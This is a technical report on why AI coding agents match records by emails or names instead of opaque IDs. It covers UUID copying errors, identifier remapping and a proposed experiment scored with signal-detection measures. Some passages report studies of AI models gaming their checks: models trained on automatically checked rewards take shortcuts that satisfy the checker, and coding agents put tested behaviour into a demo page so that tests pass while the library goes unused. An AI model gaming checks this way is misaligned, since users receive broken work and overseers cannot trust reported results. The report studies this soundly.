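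In ordinary text, the surrounding words help a model avoid copying errors. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that grammar, meaning and general knowledge limit what can come next in a sentence, whereas almost nothing limits the next digit in a random string. The letter "a" is a safe guess after "Ana Cost", but any of the 16 hexadecimal digits could follow 9d4e, so the model has to check the original. A UUID also has no check digit, so the model can't detect an error by rereading its copy alone.

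*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error. A small model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" while copying a long random key, though it had ranked the correct token just behind the wrong one. It copied the text on both sides correctly and could continue easily after the mistake because nothing in the rest of the key depended on that letter.

### How small error rates add up

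Suppose that a model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The 99.9% is an assumed figure, chosen to show the arithmetic:

one UUID: 0.999^24 ≈ 0.976

fifty UUIDs: 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.301

The model would copy a single UUID correctly 97.6% of the time, but all 50 correctly only about 30% of the time. If the identifiers were one-token numbers instead, it would copy all 50 correctly about 95% of the time. To copy all 50 UUIDs correctly in 99% of attempts, it could make no more than about one error per 120,000 tokens.

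Real errors are less regular than this. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B copied most tokens with a wide margin over the alternatives, and that its errors were concentrated where the margin was narrow. Haque and colleagues found that accuracy per item fell as lists grew longer, so a rate measured on a short list would underestimate errors on a long one.

### How well current models copy

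The best models copy random text much more accurately than the example assumes. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 random lowercase letters, 50 at each length. The models copied them almost flawlessly. At the example's 99.9% accuracy per token, they would have copied a 3,000-letter string correctly only about 37% of the time, even if each token covered three letters.

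The same models failed on long runs of a single letter, where matching the context doesn't show when to stop. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports two of Qwen3.5's attempts to copy 300 identical characters. One copy had 224 characters. The other had 79,984, probably because the model continued until it reached its output limit.

Wen and colleagues also found many failures in frontier models, but they chose strings with repeated parts. In one task, models had to turn 200 to 500 measurements, some of them from regular waves, into a Python list. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, often to well below 50%. The task resembles real agent work, but random UUIDs contain much less repetition than a wave.

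Older and smaller models do worse. Haque and colleagues asked 11 open models to copy lists of 28-digit decimals into Python code. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, copied lists of 100 numbers perfectly in all of its roughly 200 runs, but no model ever copied a list of 300 perfectly. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of the numbers, so errors in individual digits don't explain most of the drop in accuracy. Some models apparently gave up or lost their place, and others may have reached a limit on output length.

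Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested three small models on random keys much longer than a UUID. The second column shows the percentage of keys that each model copied exactly. The researchers then tried further training on copying tasks and, separately, a program called CopyGen, which compares the output with the source as the model writes.

| Model | Unaided | After training | With CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
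| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 56.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Training made a large difference for two of the three models, so poor copying is not a fixed property of language models. Earlier work also suggests this. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that UUIDs were the hardest kind of value for the model Yi-34B to retrieve from a long text. When the text exceeded 128,000 tokens, the model sometimes left out some of a UUID's 32 digits.

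None of these experiments tested UUIDs in tool calls. An agent has to choose the right identifier from several and then reproduce it, often after reading a lot of other text. The results for random strings suggest that a frontier model would rarely miscopy a single UUID, but they don't show how often it would pick the wrong one.

### Replacing UUIDs with short numbers

Hale's own experiment is closer to agent work. He gave Claude Haiku 200 items, each with a name and one of 100 class identifiers, and asked it to list every class with its items and their count. The identifiers were UUIDs in one version and integers in another. In a third, a program replaced the UUIDs with integers beforehand and restored the UUIDs afterwards.

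| Identifiers | Errors, run 1 | Errors, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 | 68 |
| Integers | 7 | 5 |
| UUIDs replaced with integers | 5 | 6 |

Copying slips probably don't account for all the extra errors. The correct answer contains 100 UUIDs, or about 2,400 tokens, so even the assumed error rate of one in a thousand tokens would produce only two or three slips. Hale's totals also include missing identifiers and wrong counts. To count the items in a class, the model has to recognize the same 24-token string in several places, and short numbers are easier to recognize as well as to copy.

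The advantage depended on the size of the task. With 100 items and 50 classes, all three versions produced two to four errors. Claude Opus 4, the stronger model, scored 80% with UUIDs and 100% with integers on an unspecified version of the task. The gap in the larger test is too wide to dismiss, although the experiment is small and both models are old. Hale's company also makes the software he used and was considering adding automatic replacement to it.

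Hale's experiment also measures the improvement that Anthropic had reported without figures. His integers have no more meaning than the UUIDs they replaced, so the gain must come from their being shorter, or from something that goes with being shorter, such as being easier to tell apart. Anthropic's guide advises tool builders to return fields such as names instead of UUIDs and other low-level identifiers where they can.

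Neither Anthropic nor Hale reports comparing names with short numbers. If agents did equally well with both, legibility would not explain their trouble with UUIDs.

### A code word that meant nothing to the agent

Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (February 2026) describes an agent with a search tool whose "top" setting controlled how many results it returned. The developers were comparing different settings, so they told the agent exactly which value to use. When the prompt required 9, GPT-4o-mini complied in only 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The developers suspected that the model knew what the setting did and was trying to improve on the value it was given, so they expected less meaning to help.

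Microsoft replaced the setting with a field called "code" and told the agent always to enter "dinosaur", without explaining the word. A program between the agent and the search service looked up "dinosaur" in a table and applied the settings it stood for, one of which was to return 9 results. The word "caterpillar" could instead stand for 18 results and a different search method. The agent entered the right word in all 1,135 calls, and Microsoft reports perfect compliance in dozens of later experiments.

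This fits the developers' explanation, but they changed more than the meaning. Many numbers are plausible values for "top", whereas the prompt gave the agent only one code word and no hint that others existed. They never tested a code such as "top-k=9", which would have restored the meaning while keeping the text fixed. The result also doesn't show that agents handle random strings well, because "dinosaur" is a short, familiar word that is meaningless only in this setting.

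Anthropic describes a similar habit in Claude, which needlessly added "2025" to its web searches, making the results worse, until Anthropic improved the search tool's description. An agent could conceivably alter a key in the same way, for example by "correcting" an unusual spelling in a customer's email address, but it would have no reason to correct the user ID 5821. An opaque identifier may be safer than a readable one in this respect, though Microsoft's test did not involve keys.

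### Identifier remapping, step by step

The third version of Hale's test used a technique called remapping. Suppose a shop identifies its customers by UUID and two of them are called Ana Costa.

| Customer | UUID in the shop's database | Number the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Costa | 3b1f0c52-9d4e-4a77-8f21-6e05d2c9b814 | 0 |
| Ana Costa | a904e7d3-51b8-4c2f-b6de-0f7318ac5e29 | 1 |
| Ben Okafor | c26d8a10-f3e7-49b5-92a4-7d1eb0536fc8 | 2 |

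1. Before the agent sees the records, a program collects all the UUIDs in them.
2. The program gives each different UUID a number and saves the pairs in a table.
3. It replaces every UUID in the records with its number.
4. The agent reads the shortened records and decides, for example, to refund customer 1.
5. The program looks up 1 in the table and puts the full UUID into the call to the payment service.

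The agent never has to write a UUID, and the shop's database doesn't have to change. The numbers also distinguish the two records named "Ana Costa". If the program had replaced the UUIDs with names, which are more meaningful, the agent could not have told the program which of the two it meant.

Hale recommends the technique for up to about 1,000 different identifiers, since larger numbers can take more than one token. His code builds a new table for each request, so customer 1 in one request may be someone else in the next. An agent that works through many steps needs a table that lasts the whole session. The blog tianpan.co suggests this, with labels such as A1 and B7 that are short but easy to tell apart.

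The same blog suggests that such labels eliminate errors from miscopied identifiers. They do eliminate garbled UUIDs, but an agent can still write 0 when it means 1. That mistake is harder to notice, because 0 belongs to a real customer and the refund would go through, whereas a garbled UUID almost certainly matches no record and so produces an error message. The same applies to any short or sequential identifier, including the user IDs 5821 and 5822. Remapping probably makes mistakes much rarer, but those that remain are more likely to affect the wrong record.

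If an agent supplies a readable field along with each identifier, a program can catch some mistakes by checking that the two match. ai4curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* recommends this for scientific databases, where models sometimes invent identifiers or attach the wrong label to a real one. In the Gene Ontology, a catalog of what genes do, GO:0005515 means "protein binding". If a model writes that identifier with the label "DNA binding", a program can look it up and reject the pair. The guide gives no error rates. With customer records, the check would catch Ben's number beside Ana's name, but it would miss a mix-up between the two Anas because both have the same label.

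### Tools that hide identifiers

Removing UUIDs from a tool's output saves tokens and seems to help agents read the rest accurately. But an agent often needs an identifier for its next step. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent searches for a user by the name "jane" and then sends a message to the user with ID 12345. If the search returned only names, the agent could send the message only through a tool that accepts names, and it might message the wrong person.

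Anthropic lets the agent choose between the concise and detailed responses in its Slack example through a setting called response_format. An agent can request the concise response to summarize a discussion, but it needs the detailed one to fetch the replies in a thread, because only the detailed response includes the identifiers.

This works if the agent knows in advance what it will need. An agent that requests the concise answer and later decides to act has to call the tool again for the identifiers. If it then searches by name, it may find a different record from the one it read about. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents choose the right format.

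Remapping UUIDs to short numbers can avoid the choice. A concise answer could list "0: Ana Costa" and "1: Ana Costa", which adds only a few tokens per record and lets the agent specify exactly which record it means. The tool, or a program between it and the agent, would then have to store which UUID each number stands for until the agent finishes its work.

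## Which explanation fits which case

Trouble copying UUIDs could lead an agent to use names in its tool calls, but this is only one of five explanations for the errors described so far, and the explanations make different predictions.

- Imitation: agents match records the way human programmers do. They should use emails and names where public code uses them, and IDs where public code uses IDs.
- Word matching: agents pick the field whose name resembles the request. A request to "match each payment to a user" should favor a column called user_id over one called email, whatever the columns contain.
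- Copying cost: agents avoid values that are hard to reproduce. They should avoid UUIDs but not short numbers, and only where they have to write the value themselves.
- Missing penalty: training and tests rarely include customers like Ana and Ben, so nothing discourages matching on a readable field. Agents should do well on ordinary test data and fail when such customers appear.
- Missing key: the agent never received the right key, or any sign that it needed one. The error should disappear once the key is in view.

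Copying cost and a missing key are alternatives to a readability preference. The other three could explain how a preference arose.

### Field names and field values

An agent that writes code to find the account behind a payment might produce either of these lines:

```python
account = find_account(email=payment.email)
account = find_account(user_id=payment.user_id)
```

Both contain only field names. The value arrives when Ben pays and the program runs, and the program copies it exactly, whether it is 5823 or a 36-character UUID. The difficulty of copying an identifier therefore can't explain why Claude matched MenuGen's payments by email, or why Codex grouped car makers by full name.

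An agent that issues a refund through a tool has to write out the customer's ID, so the difficulty of copying it can explain some errors, but only those where the ID is garbled or confused with another. It doesn't explain why agents cancelled the wrong Sophia Silva's flight, because they copied a valid reservation number and the right one would have been just as easy to copy.

The distinction between code and tool calls isn't always clear. An agent may paste a customer's ID into a test, and Codex put a value from the sample rows into a query when it wrote `Maker = 1`. A model that learned to avoid UUIDs in tool calls might also avoid them in code, though nobody seems to have tested this.

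### The five cases compared

In the table, "supports" means researchers varied the relevant factor and the result changed as the explanation predicts. "Fits" means the conditions for the explanation were present, but nobody varied them.

| Case | Imitation | Word matching | Copying cost | Missing penalty | Missing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MenuGen's email matching | Fits | Untested | Contradicts | Untested | Fits |
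| Database queries that group by name | Fits | Mixed | Contradicts | Fits | Contradicts |
| Acting on the wrong one of two matching records | Untested | Untested | Contradicts | Fits | Supports |
| Renamed program code | Untested | Supports | Supports in part | Untested | Untested |
| UUIDs in prompts and tool calls | Untested | Contradicts | Supports | Untested | Contradicts |

The last two rows concern how well models read code and handle identifiers, not which key they choose, so their support is indirect.

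The missing-key explanation has the best experimental support, but only for agents that look up records. Errors fell when the lookup showed every match, and disappeared when it returned an ID only after checking the customer's street. In Zhao and colleagues' retail experiment, the two newest models also changed the wrong account 14 times after questioning it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that didn't distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that did. But missing information isn't the only cause. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ToolSandbox, in which GPT-4o received several locations from a search and took the first without asking.

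The queries that group by name are the clearest evidence against the explanation that the agent lacked a key, because Codex had joined the tables on the ID just before it grouped by name.

Word matching is a well-supported explanation of how models read code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, the source of the Face/Off tests, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) scrambled the order of everything in a function and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarize it. The summary score fell only from 18.8 to 15.0, about the same as for intact code with placeholder names. They did not find a similar pattern in other tasks. They hypothesize that models may rely on names because names predict so much in the training data.

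This explanation accounts less well for the choice of key. When a question named the American Motor Company, Codex searched for the company's ID. Another question asked for each maker's full name and ID, so its wording favored neither column, and Codex grouped by name. For MenuGen, the prediction depends on the wording of a prompt that Karpathy didn't publish.

None of the five cases isolates imitation or a missing penalty, so the evidence for both has to come from elsewhere.

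### How often people match accounts by email

Nobody seems to have counted how often public code looks users up by email. A simple count would be misleading anyway, because login forms and password resets have to start from the address the user types.

*An Investigation of Identity-Account Inconsistency in Single Sign-On* (Liu, Gao and Wang, 2021) measured something similar in finished websites, testing 100 popular sites that let people sign in with Google. Google sends each site both an email address and a permanent user ID. The researchers set up their own accounts so that only one of the two matched what the site had stored.

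| User ID | Email address | Sites that let the user in |
|---|---|---|
| The site has none stored | Matches | 79 |
| Differs from the stored one | Matches | 52 |
| Matches | Has changed | 70 |

The first row is a case of a missing key. The user had originally registered with a password, so the site had no Google ID to compare and could only use the email address. The second row is more telling because the sites had a stored ID. A new person had taken over an old email address, and the stored ID did not match theirs, but 52 sites opened the account anyway. In the third row, 30 sites turned away the rightful user because the email address had changed.

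The researchers also describe an open-source login module for the website software Drupal. The module looks for an account by user ID, then by email address if no ID matches, and creates a new account if both searches fail. Whether an email match is enough depends on the site's settings. Models trained on public code have probably seen this kind of fallback many times.

A newer count is much lower: Eric Woodruff of the security company Semperis reports that 11 of 142 business applications, about 8%, were open to a known attack on applications that trust the email address they receive from Microsoft's login service. The count includes 38 applications tested in October and November 2025. It excludes applications that matched users by email but resisted the attack, so it doesn't show that matching by email has become rarer since 2021.

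Human programmers evidently use email addresses as keys even when a better key is available, so models could have learned the habit by imitating them. But these counts cover running services, whereas models learn from tutorials, forum answers and small projects, where the rate could be higher or lower.

### Models and human bugs

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that models copy human mistakes. They collected 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, along with the line that fixed each one. They checked whether each bug, its fix or both appeared in a large public collection of training code. They then gave small open models the code leading up to each bug and had each model complete it five times.

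The models wrote the human-written bug far more often than the fix, and most often when the training data contained only the bug. Training data that contained only the fix helped very little.

One kind of bug resembles the choice of a key, because the fix replaces one variable or field name with another. When the training data contained only the bug, StarCoder2-7B favored it over the fix in 122 of 216 such cases, by one measure based on the model's token probabilities.

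Frequency alone doesn't explain these results. In 2,335 pairs the training data contained only the fix, and in 1,109 only the bug, so the models wrote more bugs than fixes despite having seen more fixes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the bugs may look natural, since programmers wrote them at that point in the code and testing didn't catch them. When each line was scored by its least probable token, the models favored the fix in 68 to 79% of pairs. Claude's quick repair of MenuGen is consistent with this, since a model can write the faulty version even when it can recognize the better one.

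The tested models have 3 to 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current agents, and the bugs don't involve keys. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a study that found Codex's bugs also overlapped with a catalog of human bugs. The researchers attributed the overlap to the human code in Codex's training data.

Karpathy reports that Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of code for MenuGen's login service, Clerk, that apparently relied on outdated functions. Claude was probably following the Clerk code in its training data, and it may have written the payment step the same way.

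### Shortcuts that earn a reward

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines a shortcut in reinforcement learning as an answer that passes a biased checker and fails an unbiased one. Code that matches payments by email fits this definition if the biased checker is a test suite that leaves out Ben and the unbiased one includes him.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that require inferring a rule. The GPT-5 models and Olmo3, which learned from automatically checked rewards, consistently took shortcuts that satisfied the checker, while the GPT-4 models and Ministral, which did not learn this way, never did. These models differ in many other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

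Shortcuts also became more common when the puzzles were harder and when the models spent more computation on them. Extra reasoning had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-120b in the reservation task, where it led the model to open the second record. More effort may help a model find information it needs, but may do harm when a weakness in the checker is the easiest thing to find.

The missing-penalty explanation could apply to the original tau-bench and many text-to-SQL databases, because they contain no duplicates that would expose the mistake of treating names as unique. *Hybrid Querying Over Relational Databases and Large Language Models* (2024) ruled out duplicates deliberately. Its language model had to supply missing facts, such as a superhero's publisher, and couldn't have identified the superhero from an integer key. The researchers therefore used the hero's name and full name as the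 key and made sure that no pair occurred twice. This design suited their purpose, but a model can't fail such a test by treating names as unique.

However, the habit can't have started with a missing penalty, because Codex was already grouping by name in 2022. OpenAI had trained it to predict code, without rewarding it for passing tests.

Rewards could also encourage readable fields directly. Laboratories often train models against a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models tend to give higher scores for surface features such as length, formatting and confident wording, and training against them can amplify this bias. If a reward model scored code higher because it read like plain English, it might score find_by_email above a lookup through client_reference_id. This is speculation, since no study seems to have tested how reward models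 score the choice of a key.

### Ronacher's argument about forgiving tools

The programmer Armin Ronacher made a related argument about tool calls in *Better Models* (July 2026). He was investigating why Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes failed to edit files through Pi, a program that connects models to tools. Pi's editing tool accepts a list of changes, each with two fields, oldText and newText. The models added fields that don't exist, such as requireUnique and matchCase, so Pi rejected the calls. Older Claude models did not add these extra fields.

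Ronacher suspects the cause is training in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or something like it. Claude Code accepts several alternative names for the same field, silently drops fields it doesn't recognize, and repairs some malformed text. If a model trains with such software, a slightly wrong call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage it.

The same reasoning would apply to keys. If a lookup tool accepted a name, an email address or a user ID, and the practice data contained no duplicates, a model would get the same reward for using any of the three.

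This is Ronacher's strongest hypothesis, but he can't confirm it because Anthropic doesn't publish its training environments. The failure was hard to reproduce. It never appeared in a fresh one-step request, but it occurred in about 20% of attempts when he continued one user's long session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from that session halved the rate. The OpenAI Codex models he tested didn't have the problem.

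In the rejected calls Ronacher inspected, the models had copied the values exactly, including old and new text that sometimes ran to hundreds of tokens, and then invented a field name. If difficulty copying caused the errors, they would be in the long text and not in the short names. The errors stopped when Ronacher turned on a strict mode, which apparently prevents the model from writing any field the tool doesn't define.

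### Models that add an ID to every table

Models seem to give almost every new table an ID column by default, which is the strongest objection to the claim that they generally prefer readable fields. The hospital designs by GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 included columns such as hospital_id, and GPT-3.5 once referred to an ID column that didn't exist. But no one seems to have counted how often models choose surrogate keys when a natural key would also work.

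Database analysis tools show how strong the convention is among people. *DBAutoDoc* gives a column 20 extra points if its values are nearly unique, its data type is suitable, and its name is either `id` or the table's name followed by `_id`. The human-written instructions for *LLM-FK* also favor such names, along with short values and keys with as few columns as possible.

Imitation can explain both the habit and the mistakes. Public code usually gives a table an ID column, often links accounts from different services by email, and sometimes groups a report by name. A model that followed each convention where it usually appears would seem to prefer opaque keys when designing tables and readable ones when linking accounts or grouping reports. A model with a general preference for readable fields should show it in table design too.

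An ID column also doesn't help if the code ignores it. The customers table behind the faulty Ana Silva query had an ID column, and so did the car makers table that Codex grouped by full name. So counting ID columns in new databases would show how models design tables, but not which field their code uses to match a payment to a customer.

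## How to measure the preference

A test of the preference has to measure which field an agent's code uses and include cases in which the readable field is the right one. An agent that wrongly matches records by email in 25% of runs may favor email addresses, or it may just make many mistakes. If it favors them, it should make fewer mistakes when the email address is the correct key.

The experiment below is this report's own proposal, and nobody seems to have run it. The example results are invented. Many of the methods come from studies that count other technical choices that coding agents make.

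### Earlier counts of agents' choices

The closest existing method comes from *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which asked four coding agents to extend a small web application. Each task left one detail open, such as whether the new code should return a record's ID as the number 1 or as the text "1". Hidden tests accepted either version, and a separate program recorded which one the agent had written, so the researchers could score the choice separately from success. They studied six such choices in 5,625 runs.

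When the application contained no similar code to copy, all four agents returned the ID as a number in all 60 runs. That doesn't show a preference for opaque identifiers, since both options contain the same ID. Zhu and colleagues point out that in each of the six choices, the agents defaulted to the most direct option, such as returning a value just as the database stores it. A test of which field agents choose as a key must therefore make both fields equally easy to use. Otherwise, a habit of writing the shortest code could look like a preference for readability.

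Existing code had a stronger effect than these defaults. When all six related files used the opposite option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. The location of an example could also decide the result. When two of the three most closely related files returned IDs as text, gpt-6-sol copied them in none or all of its 15 runs, depending on which two. A single account lookup by email anywhere in the test application could have a similar effect, so the application should contain no account lookups.

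*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor cloud services from their own company or its partners. All models choose some services often, so the researchers used models from companies without such ties as a baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the baseline when it wrote single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often when it built a ten-file project as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them slightly less often than the baseline in single pieces of code, but 16.3 points more often in the project. A test of whether agents favor readable fields over opaque identifiers should therefore give them whole projects to build.

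Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google's services had a 90.3% share in later files that had no technical need to match. If an agent writes ten lookups in one project and uses the email address in all of them, the experimenters should count that as one choice.

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) show how to word prompts without giving away an answer. They collected 2,430 responses to requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". They worded each request in five ways and reset the project after every prompt. They report an average stability of 76% across the five wordings, though the choice of tool often changed between projects. A 2025 version of *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* also reports similar preferences across variations of its prompt.

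Ong and Vikati could not identify a main choice in 15% of responses, and 38% of those responses asked a clarifying question. An agent that asks whether email addresses can change hasn't chosen a field, and its question may be the best response. Experimenters should report such runs separately.

### One task in two versions

Suppose an agent must build a page where a shop's support staff can see each customer's messages beside their orders. The messages come from a support system separate from the one that holds the orders. Both systems store a customer number and an email address. The task has two versions.

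| | Number-correct version | Email-correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number in the support system | Copied from the shop | Assigned by the support system, so 5821 is a different person in the shop |
| Email address in the support system | Whatever address the customer wrote from | The address on the shop account, updated automatically |
| Correct key | Customer number | Email address |

The agent needs a way to find out which version it has. A few of the sample messages could quote an order number, which the agent can look up to see whose order it is. In one version, these orders show that the customer numbers lead to the right accounts and some email addresses don't. In the other, they show the reverse. Both versions should have the same number of clues, equally easy to find. Without clues, the agent could only guess, like the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study that never saw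 the second record.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when models think a tool is worth using. They asked whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Both questions require the same knowledge but have opposite answers, so a model that always says yes gets only one right. The key experiment would need about 50 such pairs from different settings, such as payments, library loans and laboratory samples.

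### What to vary

An agent might choose the email address because its column has a clear name or because its values are readable, so the experiment should vary the column name and the values separately.

| | Email addresses shown as they are | Email addresses replaced with random codes |
|---|---|---|
| Columns named customer_number and email | Names and values are readable | Only the names are readable |
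| Columns named f1 and f2 | Only the email values are readable | Neither is readable |

Each address must always have the same code, so that matching by email works as before. Companies sometimes replace addresses with codes to protect personal data, so the records needn't look strange. The placeholder names follow the renaming tests in Face/Off.

The cell in which neither names nor values are readable provides a baseline. If an agent still favors the column with the codes in this cell, something other than readability must explain the preference, such as the column's position. To control for position, half of the runs should list the email column first and half should list it second.

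The experiment also needs tasks in which the correct key is missing from one system, as it probably was in MenuGen. The agent would have to make the shop pass the missing key to the support system, which would be the shop's customer number in the number-correct version and the account's email address in the email-correct version. The experimenters should analyze these tasks separately, because an agent that doesn't add a missing key hasn't rejected it in favor of another.

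Crossing two versions of each task with two kinds of column name, two kinds of value, and a key that either exists or doesn't gives 16 conditions. Running each of 50 tasks four times in every condition would take 3,200 runs per agent. That is expensive but feasible, given that Zhu and colleagues' study included 5,625 runs.

### Scoring each run

The agent should be able to run ordinary tests, in which every customer has a unique name, a single email address and the same number in both systems. The hidden tests add customers whose records expose particular mistakes.

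| Hidden test | What fails in the number-correct version | What fails in the email-correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Two customers named Ana Costa | Matching by name | Matching by name |
| Ben writes from his work address | Matching by email | Not used |
| Carla changed her address after her first message | Matching by email | Nothing, because both systems have the new address |
| Customer 5821 is a different person in each system | Not used | Matching by number |

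Tests alone don't reliably show which field the agent chose. Code can fail for an unrelated reason, or it can try the customer number first and fall back on the email address. A person or a program must also read the code.

Reading the code can mislead too, because an agent may write a correct lookup that the finished application never uses. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found this problem in a different kind of task, when they asked two coding agents to rebuild a reusable library for displaying tables. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 tests while they worked. In 7 of those 12, the software passed at least 221 tests although part of the library was missing or unused. The agents had put the tested behavior into a demonstration page instead.

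Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library and running the tests again. If the results stayed the same, the software wasn't using those parts. A similar check would work for keys. The experimenters could blank out the email addresses in the test data and see whether the records still match, then restore them and do the same with the customer numbers.

If a program classifies the code, people should check the classifications. In the study of cloud services, two of the researchers independently labeled 400 outputs and agreed on 373. They resolved the other 27 together and used the results to improve the automatic rules. Ong and Vikati had Claude Code classify its own answers, which they acknowledge could introduce bias. Their company, Amplifying, also sells this kind of benchmark to software vendors.

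### A worked example with invented data

Suppose an agent completes 200 runs of each version, with ordinary column names and visible email addresses, and makes a clear choice in every run.

| Correct key | Agent used the number | Agent used the email address | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Email address | 10 | 190 | 5% |

The agent makes the mistake of using the email address five times as often as the opposite mistake. The gap between the error rates is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

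√(0.25 × 0.75/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 7 points, so it runs from roughly 13 to 27.

The gap is an imperfect measure of preference because it also depends on how well the agent can tell the two versions apart. An agent with error rates of 45% and 25% has the same 20-point gap but is often confused. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, provides separate measures of preference and the ability to tell the versions apart.

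### Sensitivity and criterion

Dong and colleagues give an example of why the separation matters. On a benchmark that tests when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when questions that needed the tool and questions that didn't counted equally. These scores don't show that one model rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most questions.

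In the key experiment, the agent uses the customer number in 150 of the 200 runs where the number is correct (H = 0.75) and in 10 of the 200 runs where the email address is correct (F = 0.05). Under the theory, the agent weighs the evidence for the customer number and uses the number if that evidence passes some threshold. The evidence varies from run to run, following a bell curve that is centered higher when the number is correct.

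Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centers of the two curves and measures how well the agent distinguishes the two versions. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. It is zero if the agent favors neither field and positive if the agent needs extra evidence before it uses the number.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, a positive number for larger shares and a negative number for smaller ones. In the example, z(0.75) = 0.674 and z(0.05) = −1.645, so

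d′ = 0.674 + 1.645 ≈ 2.32

c = −½ × (0.674 − 1.645) ≈ 0.49

The agent distinguishes the versions fairly well but favors the email address. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, it would make errors in about 12% of runs of each version. The confused agent, with error rates of 45% and 25%, has a sensitivity of only 0.80 and a criterion of 0.27.

A criterion of 0.49 still doesn't show that readability is the cause. The agent may favor the email address because it has learned that separate systems usually share one. The runs with coded addresses help test this. Suppose they produced the results in the second row below, with the same column names.

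| Email values | Used the number when correct | Used the number when email was correct | Gap in error rates | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 150 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 20 points | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Coded | 172 of 200 | 22 of 200 | 3 points | 2.31 | 0.07 |

Coding the addresses barely changes the agent's sensitivity but removes most of its lean. In this invented case, the readable values account for about 17 of the 20 points. If the gap had stayed near 20 with coded addresses, something else would have to be causing it, such as the column's name. The runs with columns named f1 and f2 would test this.

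The formulas fail if an agent always uses the same field, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same two measures to models' refusals, avoids this with a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, an agent that used the email address in all 400 runs would have a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of about 2.81.

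The criterion also depends on the tasks and the prompt. According to Dong and colleagues, a criterion estimated from right-or-wrong labels reflects each benchmark's mix of examples, so researchers can't compare it across benchmarks. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the criterion belongs to a model together with its prompt. The 0.49 would therefore describe one agent on one set of tasks and would be comparable only with results from the same tasks.

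### Why 200 runs are not 200 independent observations

Agents give different results when they repeat a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores from single runs of a coding benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Repeating each task therefore helps, but a new task adds more information than another run of the same one. For example, if one task has an unusually prominent email column, the agent may choose it in all ten runs, and those runs mostly show the effect of that column.

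A standard formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the size of the problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (always the same result). With 50 tasks, four runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 200 runs give as much information as 200/2.5 = 80 independent runs.

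*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require tools. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. The correlation may be different for choices of key, but these values give a rough idea of how wide the interval around the 20-point gap could be.

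| Layout of the 200 runs in each version | Interval if the correlation is 0.3 | Interval if the correlation is 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | ±7 points | ±7 points |
| 50 tasks, 4 runs each | ±9 points | ±12 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | ±13 points | ±19 points |
| 10 tasks, 20 runs each | ±17 points | ±27 points |

With only ten tasks and a high correlation, even a 20-point gap could be due to chance. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise find that, for a fixed number of runs, using more tasks is better than repeating each task more often. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

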